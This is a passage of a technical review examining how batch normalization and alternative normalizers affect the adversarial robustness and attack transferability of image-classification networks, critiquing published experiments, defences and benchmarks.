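The CIFAR-10 results have a similar ceiling. Perturbations from every unnormalized surrogate fool every target except AlexNet on at least 96.6% of images, whichever attack Benz and colleagues use. The averages in the last column are near 90% because they combine five targets with fooling rates close to 100% and AlexNet, with rates of 41% to 53%. These results confirm the direction of the effect but give little information about its size.

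On ImageNet, removing BN from ResNet50 lowers clean accuracy by five points, but adversarial perturbations made on the network transfer much better. A surrogate's success therefore cannot be explained simply by how well it has learned the task.

These figures call for some caution because Benz and colleagues give no error margins and do not report training each surrogate several times. The training settings are also unknown for the ImageNet VGG19 pair, though not for the ResNets. Still, chance alone is very unlikely to have produced 83 wins out of 84, even though many of the comparisons share a surrogate.

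Benz and colleagues present removing BN from the surrogate as a practical way to strengthen an attack, along with stopping the surrogate's training early or using adversarial training, which takes more compute.

### Why the gains against targets with BN differ

The two groups disagree about how much an attacker gains by removing BN from the surrogate when the target has BN. Benz and colleagues' ImageNet targets come from architectures that normally use BN, and their VGG19 target must also have BN, since attacks from the VGG19 surrogate with BN succeed on it 100% of the time. Under I-FGSM, removing BN from the VGG19 surrogate raised the success rate by 12.0 to 18.8 points on each of the other five targets. Galloway and colleagues found gains of 2.1 to 4.9 points.

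The difference in metric explains little of this. Galloway and colleagues count images that the target would misclassify without any attack, but these images are the same for both surrogates and largely cancel out. Counting only the images that the target first classified correctly, about three quarters of the total, would widen the gaps by about a third, to at most 7 points.

The attacks also differ in strength. In Galloway and colleagues' test, ten steps of 0.005 can move a standardized pixel value by at most 0.05, or about 3/255. Benz and colleagues don't state the budget or the number of steps for their transfer attacks, but the attacks were evidently much stronger. Their ResNet50 surrogate with BN fooled MobileNetV2 on 73.4% of images under I-FGSM. Wang and colleagues, with a ResNet-50 surrogate, ten steps and a budget of 16/255, managed 33.6% on the same architecture. (Part of that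 difference could come from the particular trained weights.)

A very small perturbation rarely changes the target's prediction, whichever surrogate it comes from, so a small budget should shrink the gap between surrogates. This is probably part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it, because the gaps against unnormalized targets were 16.5 to 20.4 points at the same budget.

The remaining factor is architecture. Galloway and colleagues use only VGG networks, so their surrogate with BN closely resembles their targets with BN. If similarity helps a surrogate, it should help most between these networks, and much less when the attacker moves from a VGG to a DenseNet or an Inception network. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) provides independent evidence that family matters. It tested transfer between 306 ordered pairs of ImageNet networks. In most cases, adversarial examples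 transferred only within the surrogate's own family, with some VGG networks as the exception.

In Benz and colleagues' I-FGSM results, removing BN from ResNet50 eliminated about two thirds of the attack's failures on ResNet152, the target most closely related to it, and somewhat over half on Inception-v3. The failure rate fell from 13.8% to 4.5% of images on ResNet152 and from 65.8% to 27.9% on Inception-v3. These figures give no sign that BN in the surrogate reduces transfer less when the target is similar. The gains in percentage points can look like further support for such an effect, since they were 9.3 on ResNet152 and 37.9 on Inception-v3. But the surrogate with BN already fooled ResNet152 on 86.2% of images, so a gain of 37.9 points was impossible there.

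Separating these explanations would require attacking VGG targets with and without BN from a ResNet surrogate with and without BN, at several budgets. Benz and colleagues had the surrogates but did not report results for ImageNet targets without BN. Their only target that probably lacks BN is AlexNet on CIFAR-10, because the architecture predates BN. Under I-FGSM, removing BN from the surrogate improved transfer to AlexNet by 10.8 points with VGG16 and 16.8 points with ResNet18. The gains on the other targets are similar, but the ceiling limits them, so we can't learn much from the comparison.

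The number of steps could also matter separately from the budget, but neither group varied it in a transfer test.

### Batch normalization in the target

The results so far concern BN in the surrogate. In *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2021) concluded that BN in the target model makes it easier to attack with transferred perturbations.

Naseer and colleagues studied targeted attacks, which succeed only if the model gives one particular wrong label, such as "fire truck". These attacks are much harder to transfer than untargeted ones. With a ResNet50 surrogate and a budget of 16/255, PGD made a VGG19 with BN give the chosen label on only 0.92% of images. Naseer and colleagues instead train a second network, a generator, to perturb images of any kind so that the surrogate's outputs for them resemble its outputs for real images of the chosen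 class. With the same surrogate, target and budget, this raised the success rate to 78.15%.

In an appendix, Naseer and colleagues trained such generators on DenseNet and ResNet surrogates and attacked VGG networks with and without BN. The perturbations transferred better to the VGG networks with BN, on average across ten chosen classes with 49,950 images for each. They took this to mean that BN makes a network more vulnerable to targeted transfer attacks, despite its higher clean accuracy.

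But DenseNets and ResNets normally have BN themselves, so the result may depend on the choice of surrogate, as it does in Galloway and colleagues' experiments. When their VGG11 surrogate has BN, VGG16 keeps 54.1% accuracy with BN and 61.6% without it, so BN seems to weaken the target. When the surrogate lacks BN, VGG16 keeps 49.6% with BN and 43.8% without it, so BN seems to strengthen the target. The same reversal occurs for VGG13 and VGG19. Differences in clean accuracy are too small to explain it, since BN raises clean accuracy by less than two points for VGG16 and VGG19.

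Naseer and colleagues' result therefore agrees with the half of Galloway and colleagues' experiment that resembles it, and similarity between surrogate and target would explain both. If so, a target with BN is easier to attack because attackers usually use surrogates with BN. This still puts the defender at a disadvantage, but the disadvantage could disappear if attackers switched to surrogates without BN. Targeted attacks might also behave differently from the untargeted ones Galloway and colleagues used, and no one seems to have tested targeted attacks using a surrogate without BN.

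Other figures from Naseer and colleagues suggest that the effect may be modest. Perturbations from their ResNet50 surrogate succeed on 78.8% of images against VGG16 and 78.15% against VGG19 with BN. When they train the generator on four ResNets together, the rates are 89.1% and 90.43%. The VGG16 appears to lack BN, since its clean accuracy matches that of torchvision's unnormalized version. However, the two targets also differ in depth, so these figures can't isolate the effect of BN.

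### An uncontrolled variable in transfer benchmarks

Research on transfer attacks mostly uses surrogates with BN because the popular architectures include it. For example, the convolutional surrogates in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability via Component-Wise Transformation* (2025) are ResNet-18, ResNet-101, ResNeXt-50 and DenseNet-121, all of which have BN in their standard form.

Large benchmarks do the same. Wang and colleagues compared more than a hundred attacks in 2026, with ResNet-50 as the default surrogate. For attacks that use several surrogates at once, they added VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3, but they don't specify whether their VGG-16 has BN. They list practices that make comparisons unfair, but don't include normalization. They also recommend that everyone use torchvision's updated ResNet weights, since stronger data augmentation made those networks more robust.

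*Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) presents TA-Bench, a benchmark with a wider range of surrogates. Its ten surrogates include convolutional networks, vision transformers (which process an image as a sequence of patches) and a network with neither convolutions nor attention. One of the ten is VGG-19 with BN, but the benchmark doesn't include VGG-19 without BN or vary BN within any other architecture.

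The effect is too well known for obscurity to explain this. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) includes Benz and colleagues' finding that surrogates without BN transfer better. Benchmark designers also control for smaller effects. Li and colleagues, for instance, checked whether to resize and crop adversarial images as each target normally does. With I-FGSM and a ResNet-50 surrogate, this changed the targets' average accuracy from 86.16% to 87.79%. Removing BN changed Benz and colleagues' corrected averages by between 6.5 and 23 points.

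Comparing attacks on the same surrogate with BN still ranks them fairly for that surrogate, but the size of each improvement may not carry over to other surrogates. With VGG19 on ImageNet, replacing I-FGSM by DI-FGSM gains 15.2 points if the surrogate has BN but only 8.5 if it doesn't. Plain I-FGSM on the surrogate without BN reaches 57.8%, slightly more than any of the three improved attacks reaches with BN. For ResNet50, the gain from DI-FGSM falls from 20.3 points to 7.7 when BN is removed, partly because of the ceiling on success rates. Some of the gain from a better attack may therefore come from compensating for a weakness of the surrogate that the attacker could also have avoided by training a different network.

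Comparisons between architectures are harder to interpret, because architectures that differ in BN often differ in other ways too. In *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, for example, adversarial examples made on VGG networks transferred unusually well. The original VGG architecture has no BN, while ResNets, DenseNets and later Inception networks have it. If the study used the original VGG architecture, the lack of BN could be part of the reason.

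Later results are consistent with this suspicion but don't confirm it. In TA-Bench, VGG-19 has BN and is no better a surrogate than ResNet-50. I-FGSM examples from VGG-19 leave the other networks with an average accuracy of 91.21%, compared with 87.79% for examples from ResNet-50. But Benz and colleagues' VGG19 without BN also transfers worse (57.8%) than their ResNet50 with BN (69.1%), so removing BN doesn't make VGG19 an exceptional surrogate. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) found no dominant family of surrogates against commercial image recognition services.

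Comparisons with vision transformers, which use layer normalization instead of BN, have the same problem. Li and colleagues found that transformers generally make better surrogates than traditional convolutional networks, but the result depends on the attack. Under plain I-FGSM, ResNet-50 is the best of the ten surrogates. With a stronger attack that combines several input augmentations with momentum, examples from the transformer ViT-B reduce the target models' average accuracy to 32.74%, compared with 35.70% for examples from ResNet-50. Three of the transformers share an architecture but perform quite differently as surrogates, which Li and colleagues attribute to training. Because the networks differ in so many ways, these figures don't show what the absence of BN contributes.

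### Normalizer-free networks

Deleting BN from a ResNet, as Benz and colleagues did, makes it less accurate, so their surrogates with and without BN differ in accuracy as well as normalization. Normalizer-free networks, which are designed to train without BN, could remove much of the difference in accuracy.

*Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (2022) traces their development. Early versions relied on careful initialization. SkipInit, for example, starts each residual block close to the identity, so that signals and gradients pass through a deep network at a stable size. These networks trained reliably but remained less accurate than well-tuned networks with BN. Later versions closed the gap by normalizing the weights instead of the activations:

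$$\hat W_{ij}=k\,\frac{W_{ij}-\mu_i}{\sigma_i\sqrt{N}}$$

Here $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of the $N$ weights in filter $i$, and $k$ is a scaling factor. The formula does not depend on the images, so the network uses no batch statistics in training and does not switch to running statistics afterwards. Another technique, limiting the size of gradients relative to the weights, made it possible to train with large batches and strong data augmentation.

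*High-Performance Large-Scale Image Recognition Without Normalization* (2021), which introduced the best-known of these networks, has a section on transfer learning. After pre-training on a larger dataset and fine-tuning on ImageNet, the networks beat their counterparts with BN by about one percentage point. Benz and colleagues left adversarial transfer from these networks to future work, and no one appears to have published a measurement since. If perturbations from a normalizer-free ResNet still transferred much better than those from a ResNet with BN and the same clean accuracy, a poorer fit to the data could no longer explain the gain. If they transferred no better, the gain that Benz and colleagues found would have to come from something other than the absence of BN alone.

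## Replacing batch normalization with other normalizers

Deleting BN from a network removes both normalization and the use of batch and running statistics. Replacing it with layer, group or instance normalization, which use each image's own statistics, removes only the latter. If these normalizers are just as harmful as BN, batch and running statistics are not the cause.

### White-box accuracy under standard training

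Benz and colleagues trained seven networks in five versions each. These are their accuracies in percent under PGD with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.25:

| Images and network | None | Batch | Layer | Group | Instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, VGG11 | 63.91 | 51.22 | 56.77 | 56.37 | 45.82 |
| SVHN, VGG16 | 62.24 | 52.90 | 59.55 | 59.50 | 47.43 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | 51.30 | 39.31 | 42.41 | 39.43 | 31.38 |
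| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 34.02 | 28.61 | 28.92 | 26.73 | 13.44 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | 29.24 | 9.15 | 7.24 | 6.43 | 10.80 |
| ImageNet, ResNet18 | 30.44 | 16.79 | 19.72 | 19.76 | 14.29 |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 28.00 | 19.50 | 17.38 | 20.34 | 13.65 |

All 28 normalized networks are less robust than the unnormalized network in the same row. On average, robustness falls by 9.6 points with layer normalization, 10.1 with group normalization, 11.7 with BN and 17.5 with instance normalization. Layer and group normalization each reduce robustness less than BN in five of the seven rows, but some of those margins are tiny, so the order of these three is uncertain.

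Therefore, neither dependence on the batch nor the switch to running statistics is necessary for the vulnerability, though either could still add to it in networks with BN.

The table gives another reason to doubt that higher accuracy is what makes normalized networks fragile. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, instance normalization lowered clean accuracy in four of five networks, and those four still lost 14 to 21 points of robust accuracy.

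Benz and colleagues suspect that instance normalization does worst because it erases each image's contrast and other aspects of style. An attacker can change these only by altering pixels a lot, so a network that ignores them has to rely on more fragile patterns. In line with this, their VGG16 with instance normalization was unusually robust to changes in contrast. The idea doesn't explain the result for the CIFAR-10 ResNet50, where instance normalization was the most robust of the four normalizers.

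In one smaller comparison, by contrast, layer normalization did not seem to reduce robustness. In *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach*, Awais, Shamshad and Bae (2020) attacked CIFAR-10 networks with PGD and measured 29.0% accuracy without normalization, 30.1% with layer normalization and 23.8% with BN. However, the unnormalized network was probably undertrained, since it reached only 82.9% accuracy on clean images, against 89.4% with layer normalization.

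### Transfer between networks with different normalizers

Dong, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Random Normalization Aggregation for Adversarial Defense*, trained CIFAR-10 networks with five normalizers and tested the adversarial examples from each network on all the others. (This is not the Dong who introduced MI-FGSM.) One of the five, batch group normalization, computes its statistics across the channels in a group as well as the images in a batch and, like BN, uses running statistics at test time.

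The networks kept around 50% accuracy on seven-step PGD examples made from their own gradients, and in most cases around 70% on examples made from a network with a different normalizer. These figures evidently describe the adversarially trained networks, although Dong and colleagues also tested networks with ordinary training.

They attribute most of the 20-point gap to the change of normalizer. However, the two networks in each pair also have separately trained weights, and attacks usually weaken when transferred to another network. The comparison needs a control that measures transfer between two separately trained networks that both use BN. The matrix doesn't include one, because its diagonal contains white-box attacks.

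Surrogates can be compared more cleanly when they attack the same target. A target network with layer normalization kept 71.29% accuracy on adversarial examples from the surrogate with batch normalization and 74.34% on those from the surrogate with instance normalization. The surrogate with instance normalization was therefore weaker, and Dong and colleagues report relatively low success rates for it under both kinds of training.

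They also compared the directions of the loss gradients in pairs of networks. The gradients of networks with BN were much more similar to those of networks with batch group normalization than to those of networks with instance normalization. This supports the earlier suggestion that a surrogate with BN has an advantage when the target also has BN.

### A bound on transfer

Dong and colleagues explain their matrix with a theorem, adapted from earlier work on ensembles. It limits the success rate $T$ of a perturbation that pushes two networks $a$ and $b$ towards a label the attacker has chosen:

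$$T\le\frac{R_a+R_b}{\ell_{\min}-\epsilon\,g_{\max}\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{1+S}{2}}\right)-\epsilon^2\beta_{\max}}$$

$R_a$ and $R_b$ are the networks' average losses on ordinary data (their empirical risks), and $\ell_{\min}$ is the smallest loss that either network gives for the attacker's label before the attack. $S$ is an upper limit on the cosine similarity of the two networks' gradients. $g_{\max}$ is the length of the largest gradient in either network, and $\beta_{\max}$ measures how quickly the gradient changes along its own direction. Higher similarity, larger gradients and stronger curvature all shrink the denominator, which loosens the limit.

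Similarity has a fairly weak effect in this formula. Lowering $S$ from 1 to 0 reduces the factor in parentheses only from 2 to 1.71, which has the same effect as making the gradients 15% shorter. For example, with $R_a+R_b=1$, $\ell_{\min}=4$, $\epsilon g_{\max}=1$ and $\epsilon^2\beta_{\max}=0.5$, the limit on the success rate falls from 67% to 56%.

The normalizer enters through the gradient. Let $g$ be the loss gradient at the output of a normalization layer, restricted to a group of $G$ activations, and let $\hat y$ be the normalized activations. At test time BN multiplies the gradient by a constant, so its squared length before the layer is

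$$\frac{\gamma^2}{\sigma^2}\lVert g\rVert^2$$

With group normalization it is

$$\frac{\gamma^2}{\sigma^2}\left(\lVert g\rVert^2-\frac{1}{G}\Big(\sum_i g_i\Big)^2-\frac{1}{G}\,(g\cdot\hat y)^2\right)$$

The two subtracted terms remove the gradient's components in two directions that don't affect the loss. Adding the same amount to every activation in a group raises the group's mean by that amount, so the output stays the same. Stretching the activations around their mean doesn't change the output either. Each group removes two directions, so using smaller, more numerous groups removes more directions. Instance normalization has the smallest groups, and Dong and colleagues conclude that it makes the loss smoothest and transfer lowest.

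This conclusion depends on the strong assumption that the two networks have the same weights, $g$, $\gamma$ and $\sigma$. Separately trained networks, like those in the transfer matrix, have different weights. Even with shared weights, changing one normalizer changes the activations in all later layers and therefore $g$.

The bound also uses the larger of the two networks' gradients, $g_{\max}$. When one network has BN and the other has instance normalization, the larger gradient is the BN network's under the theorem's assumptions, however smooth the other network is. Lower gradient similarity is then the only reason in the formula to expect poor transfer between them. Besides, a lower upper bound on transfer doesn't mean that actual transfer is lower, and researchers dispute whether smoother surrogates transfer worse.

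### Choosing a normalizer at random

Dong and colleagues based a defence, Random Normalization Aggregation, on the poor transfer of adversarial examples between normalizers. It replaces each BN layer with a set of normalizers, and the network picks one at random in every layer each time it processes an image. The convolution weights stay the same. Their ResNet-18 has 20 normalization layers, so choosing between BN and instance normalization in each gives $2^{20}$ possible paths, about a million. An attacker who knows all the weights still doesn't know which path the network will use next. During training, Dong and colleagues compute each adversarial example on one random path and update the network on another.

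On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, the defended ResNet-18 kept 65.61% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 47.69% for an adversarially trained ResNet-18 with BN. Clean accuracy also rose, from 81.84% to 84.29%.

The AutoAttack figure is suspicious, however, because the defended network did worse under 20-step PGD (60.69%). AutoAttack is normally the stronger test. It was stronger than PGD against all of Dong and colleagues' networks with a single normalizer, but weaker against all four of their defended CIFAR networks.

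A likely reason is that AutoAttack stops attacking an image once it finds a perturbation that works. Against a random network, that perturbation may have fooled only one path, and the next path may classify the image correctly. Dong and colleagues observed this effect with PGD. Accuracy was 78.58% when the attack stopped at the first misclassification and 59.79% when it used all its steps. They call the early-stopping version "adaptive" but acknowledge that it is relatively weak.

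The PGD result is therefore the better estimate. Ten repetitions gave accuracies between 59.15% and 60.72%, which reduces the gain over the BN network's AutoAttack accuracy from 18 points to about 12.

Even the PGD result is only an upper limit on robustness. Attacks on random networks usually average the gradient over many randomly chosen paths at each step, a method called expectation over transformation. The perturbation then has to work for most paths, much as an attack on several surrogates has to work for all of them. Dong and colleagues mention this method in discussing earlier work but report no attack that uses it. Increasing the number of PGD steps to 100 barely changed their result.

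Experience with other random defences suggests caution. According to CleverHans' *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?* (2022), averaging helps an attacker only if a defence is random enough, and otherwise an ordinary attack with more and smaller steps is sufficient. Since extra steps achieved so little here, averaging is the obvious attack to try, but it may not be enough. In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) studied a defence that randomly transforms the input image. The common averaged attack reduced its accuracy by 19%, and their stronger attack by 83%.

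It isn't clear whether later work has broken Dong and colleagues' defence, but its success depends heavily on which normalizers it mixes. Under AutoAttack, a mixture of group and layer normalization kept only 47.96% accuracy, about the same as BN alone. *Adversarial Robustness through Random Weight Sampling*, which proposes a later random defence, describes such sensitivity to hand-tuned settings as a general weakness of the approach.

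### Why adversarial training favours batch normalization

Dong and colleagues' adversarially trained networks with a single normalizer rank differently from Benz and colleagues' networks. These are their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Normalizer | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Share of clean accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | 81.84% | 47.69% | 58% |
| Batch group | 77.28% | 46.12% | 60% |
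| Group | 76.69% | 41.83% | 55% |
| Layer | 79.81% | 41.48% | 52% |
| Instance | 77.07% | 38.30% | 50% |

BN was also the most robust single normalizer under AutoAttack with a WideResNet, and with both architectures on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 categories. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) likewise reports that BN made networks more robust than group or instance normalization did in experiments repeated three times, with the clearest advantage on Tiny-ImageNet.

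These results don't contradict those of Benz and colleagues, whose table describes standard training. When Benz and colleagues trained only on adversarial images, BN made no difference to robust accuracy. Dong and colleagues didn't include an unnormalized network in their comparison, so BN could be better than the other normalizers under adversarial training and still be no better than using none.

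Part of BN's lead comes from its higher clean accuracy. But in all four combinations of network and dataset, the two normalizers with running statistics also kept a larger share of their clean accuracy than the three that use each image's own statistics. One possible reason is that adversarial training computes the running averages partly from adversarial images, so the averages suit the images the network later receives.

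Instance normalization had the lowest accuracy in three of these four comparisons and in six of the seven by Benz and colleagues. Its poor robustness seems to depend less on the kind of training than BN's ranking does.

### RobustNorm

Other researchers have altered BN instead of replacing it. Awais and colleagues think BN makes networks vulnerable because its running statistics come from clean images and don't fit adversarial ones, and they support this by swapping in batch statistics at test time. Their alternative, RobustNorm, subtracts the mean but divides by a power of the range:

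$$y=\frac{x-\mu}{r^{\,p}},\qquad r=\max(x)-\min(x)$$

A learned scale and shift follow, as in BN. Awais and colleagues chose the range because it needs no estimate of the whole distribution and is highly sensitive to outliers, which they associate with adversarial noise. They set $p=0.2$ because training converged fastest at that value, although some other values gave better robustness.

These are some of their CIFAR-10 results, in percent, under PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack (CW), which searches for a small perturbation that causes an error instead of working within a fixed budget:

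| Network | PGD, BN | PGD, RobustNorm | CW, BN | CW, RobustNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet38 | 20.80 | 72.28 | 12.74 | 29.17 |
| ResNet50 | 26.29 | 67.53 | 12.53 | 32.19 |
| VGG11 | 62.79 | 78.24 | 42.88 | 61.57 |
| VGG16 | 51.52 | 79.28 | 30.13 | 50.10 |

RobustNorm's gains are large, but the comparison is uneven because RobustNorm takes its mean and range from the batch of test images, while BN uses running statistics. A second version of RobustNorm stores the mean and performs about as well, but still takes its range from the test batch. On ImageNet, a ResNet18 kept 4.4% accuracy under PGD with BN and 20.5% with RobustNorm. BN reached 19.0% with test-batch statistics, so the new formula itself added only 1.5 points. On CIFAR-10, the formula seems to have added more, since the ResNet38 kept about 52% with BN and test-batch statistics.

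RobustNorm's small power may also explain its CIFAR-10 gains. If the activations become ten times larger, BN divides by a standard deviation that is also ten times larger, so its output doesn't change. RobustNorm divides by a number only $10^{0.2}\approx1.6$ times larger, so its output grows 6.3-fold. It barely controls the scale of the activations and may be more robust simply because it is closer to no normalization. Awais and colleagues' explanation concerns inaccurate running statistics and doesn't depend on this weak scaling. Testing a network that only subtracts the mean would help to separate the two explanations.

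### Stein shrinkage

Ivolgina, Fletcher and Vemuri (2025), in *Admissibility of Stein Shrinkage for Batch Normalization*, start from a classical result in statistics. When someone estimates three or more means from noisy data, pulling all the estimates towards a fixed point such as zero reduces their total expected squared error. A BN layer estimates a mean and a variance for every channel, so it could benefit from the same trick. For $k$ channels with $n$ activations each, their layer uses

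$$\mu^{\mathrm{JS}}=\left(1-\frac{(k-2)\,s^2}{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}\right)\mu,\qquad \big(\sigma_i^{\mathrm{JS}}\big)^2=\frac{n}{n+1}\,\sigma_i^2+\lambda V$$

Here $\mu$ is the list of channel means, $s^2$ is an estimate of its variance, $V$ is the geometric mean of the channel variances, and $\lambda$ is a constant between 0 and roughly $4/n$.

They trained ResNet-9 networks on CIFAR-10. Under PGD with a budget of 0.03 and a batch size of 128, accuracy was 0% with BN, 5.3% when they shrank only the means, and 24.54% when they also corrected the variances. With a batch size of 64, the full method reached 32.05%, compared with 0.19% for BN. On Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes in which the network labels every pixel, the average overlap between predicted and true regions rose from 1.8% to 10.4% with a batch size of eight.

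Ivolgina and colleagues argue that the corrected variance is larger, which lowers the layer's slope $\gamma/\sigma$ and makes the network less sensitive. But the correction is very small. For 64 channels, a batch of 128 images and an 8-by-8 grid, $n$ is 8,192 and $\lambda$ is at most 0.0005. The correction then raises the variance of a channel with variance $V$ by only 0.04%, and it lowers the variance of any channel above about $4V$. Only channels with almost no variance would change much. Training can also adjust $\gamma$ to compensate.

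A correction of this size is unlikely to raise accuracy from 5.3% to 24.54%, so the layers may differ in some other way. Ivolgina and colleagues don't say whether their layer uses running or batch statistics at test time. If it uses batch statistics and their standard BN doesn't, that difference alone could produce a large gain, as it did for Awais and colleagues.

The results also suggest that the statistically correct formula is not what matters. An earlier method also applied the formula for means to the variances, which Ivolgina and colleagues consider a theoretical error. At a budget of 0.03, it kept 28.36%, 28.62% and 25.5% accuracy with batches of 32, 64 and 128, compared with 27.46%, 32.05% and 24.54% for the corrected method.

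Their theorems show at most that shrinkage estimates the statistics more accurately for data with added independent random noise. An attacker's perturbation isn't independent noise, because it depends on both the image and the network. The printed proof for the means also has a gap. For a positive random quantity $W$, it requires the average of $1/W^2$ to be no larger than $1/(\text{average of }W)^2$, but Jensen's inequality gives the opposite inequality.

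### Whether the gains survive an adaptive attack

Neither group tried an adaptive attack, which is one designed with the particular defence in mind, and even their standard attacks look weak.

Ivolgina and colleagues ran only five PGD steps of 1/255 on CIFAR-10, which can change a pixel value by about 0.02 in total, but the budgets they report range from 0.03 to 0.3. At the larger budgets, most of the perturbation must therefore be PGD's initial random noise.

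Awais and colleagues' ResNet20 with BN kept 23.1% accuracy under PGD with a budget of 0.02, or about 5/255. This is surprisingly high for a network with standard training, since Benz and colleagues' ResNet50 with BN kept only 36.4% at 1/255. If the attack was too weak to measure BN's robustness properly, the results may overstate RobustNorm's robustness too. The ResNet38's drop from 72.28% under PGD to 29.17% under CW also suggests that the PGD attack may have been too weak, although the two attacks limit the perturbation differently.

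A proper test of RobustNorm would attack it with many more steps and several random starts, and would compute gradients through the mean and range of the batch. It would also vary the other images in the batch, because the prediction depends on them and an attacker might control some of them. If the shrinkage layer uses batch statistics, the same test would suit it. One could also check for gradient masking with attacks generated on a different network, as Galloway and colleagues did.

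### Which replacements researchers have tried as surrogates

Such transfer tests would also help assess the second claim, which has much less evidence for other normalizers. Benz and colleagues crafted their transferable attacks only on networks with BN or with no normalization. Dong and colleagues used layer, group and instance normalization in surrogates but had no unnormalized surrogate for comparison. Awais and colleagues and Ivolgina and colleagues did not test transfer, so no one seems to know how well attacks crafted on RobustNorm or shrinkage networks transfer.

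Benz and colleagues did run a related experiment on VGG16 with all five options. They took an image from one class and changed it, without any budget, until a network's last hidden layer responded as it would to an image from another class. They then checked how often the other networks also assigned the changed image to that second class. For ordinarily trained networks, the average rates were:

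| Network used to change the images | Average rate on the other four networks |
|---|---|
| No normalization | 73.5% |
| Group | 56.4% |
| Layer | 56.3% |
| Batch | 52.5% |
| Instance | 36.6% |

Each average leaves out the network that produced the images, so the five sets of targets differ slightly. These differences are far too small to explain the gap between no normalization and any normalizer. Instance normalization again ranks last, as it did in Dong and colleagues' transfer tests. If attacks within a small perturbation budget follow the same pattern, replacing BN with group or layer normalization would improve a surrogate only a little, and an attacker would gain much more by using no normalization.

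## Switching between running, batch and adversarial statistics

Replacing BN with another normalizer means training a new network, which changes the weights as well as the normalizer. With a trained BN network, researchers can run a more controlled experiment by keeping every weight and affine parameter fixed and changing only the mean and variance that each layer uses. They can use the stored running statistics, the statistics of the current batch, or running statistics re-estimated from adversarial images.

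### The gradient under batch statistics

With running statistics, a BN layer multiplies the gradient by the constant $\gamma/\sigma$. With batch statistics, the mean and standard deviation depend on the activations too, and the chain rule adds terms. Let $a_1,\dots,a_m$ be one channel's activations over every image and position in the batch, and let $\hat a_i=(a_i-\mu)/\sigma$. Raising $a_i$ slightly changes the mean at the rate $1/m$ and the standard deviation at the rate $\hat a_i/m$. The layer's output $z_j$ for activation $j$ therefore changes at the rate

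$$\frac{\partial z_j}{\partial a_i}=\frac{\gamma}{\sigma}\left(\delta_{ij}-\frac{1}{m}-\frac{\hat a_i\hat a_j}{m}\right)$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i=j$ and 0 otherwise. Let $g_j$ be the derivative of the batch's total loss with respect to $z_j$. Summing over the batch gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_i}=\frac{\gamma}{\sigma}\left(g_i-\frac{1}{m}\sum_j g_j-\hat a_i\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_j g_j\hat a_j\right)$$

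With running statistics, only the $g_i$ term remains. The formula for batch statistics matches the one for group normalization, except that the group spans every image in the batch. A perturbation that raises a channel by the same amount in every image therefore does not change the output, whereas with running statistics it would pass through in full.

Suppose four images each have one activation in a channel, with values 1, 1, 3 and 3. The mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1. Let $\gamma=1$, and suppose the attacker cares only about the first image, so that $g$ is 1 for that image and 0 for the others. With running statistics of the same values, the gradients are 1, 0, 0 and 0. With batch statistics, they are 0.5, −0.5, 0 and 0. The first image's activation then has half the influence on its own output that it had with running statistics, and raising the second image's activation lowers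 the first image's output.

A batch of four exaggerates the influence of one image on another. In a batch of 128, each image contributes 1/128 of each mean, so its influence on any other image is small unless the attacker controls many images. An attacker can do so in test-time adaptation, where a deployed classifier adjusts itself to the unlabelled images it receives. *Sample-Wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) simulates an attacker who submits perturbed images to such a service while other people use it. Other users' images that carry a certain trigger pattern then receive a label the attacker chose in about 90% of cases. The attacker optimizes the perturbations on a copy of the classifier with fixed weights, where images can affect each other only through the batch statistics. The attacked service also updates its parameters, so the batch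 statistics may not fully explain the success rate.

### Crafting in one mode and evaluating in another

An attack uses the network to compute the perturbation and then to classify the perturbed input, and the batch normalization statistics can differ between these two steps.

| Statistics while crafting | Statistics while evaluating | What the accuracy measures |
|---|---|---|
| Running | Running | White-box robustness of the deployed network |
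| Batch | Batch | White-box robustness of a network that normalizes each test batch |
| Running | Batch | Transfer from the deployed network to the same weights in batch mode |
| Batch | Running | Transfer from batch mode to the deployed network |

The mixed cases are transfer tests even though they involve a single set of weights, because the attacker's gradients belong to a different function from the one that classifies the images. High accuracy in these cases shows only that the perturbations don't carry over. The last case is easy to produce by accident, since a programmer only has to forget to put the network in test mode before attacking it. (In the usual software, each forward pass then also updates the running statistics, so the network changes slightly during the attack.)

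The effect of using batch statistics also depends on how many images in the test batch are adversarial. If all of them are, the batch mean includes the shift their perturbations have in common, and normalization subtracts it. If one adversarial image is batched with 127 clean ones, it barely changes the mean, so almost none of that shift is removed.

### A large gain from switching at test time

Awais and colleagues trained networks with BN in the ordinary way and then measured their accuracy on adversarial images with running statistics and with batch statistics. They retrained nothing. These are their results under I-FGSM, in percent, with running statistics first in each pair:

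| Images | Budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.2 | 99.2 / 99.1 | 7.7 / 69.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.06 | 93.7 / 93.6 | 1.5 / 32.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.02 | 92.1 / 87.2 | 23.1 / 46.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.02 | 68.9 / 58.7 | 7.3 / 18.6 |
| ImageNet | 0.008 | 62.7 / 63.5 | 4.0 / 18.0 |

The ImageNet network is a ResNet18 and the others are ResNet20s. VGG networks gained less. On CIFAR-10, a VGG16 rose from 53.7% to 57.6%, while a ResNet50 rose from 29.1% to 55.1%.

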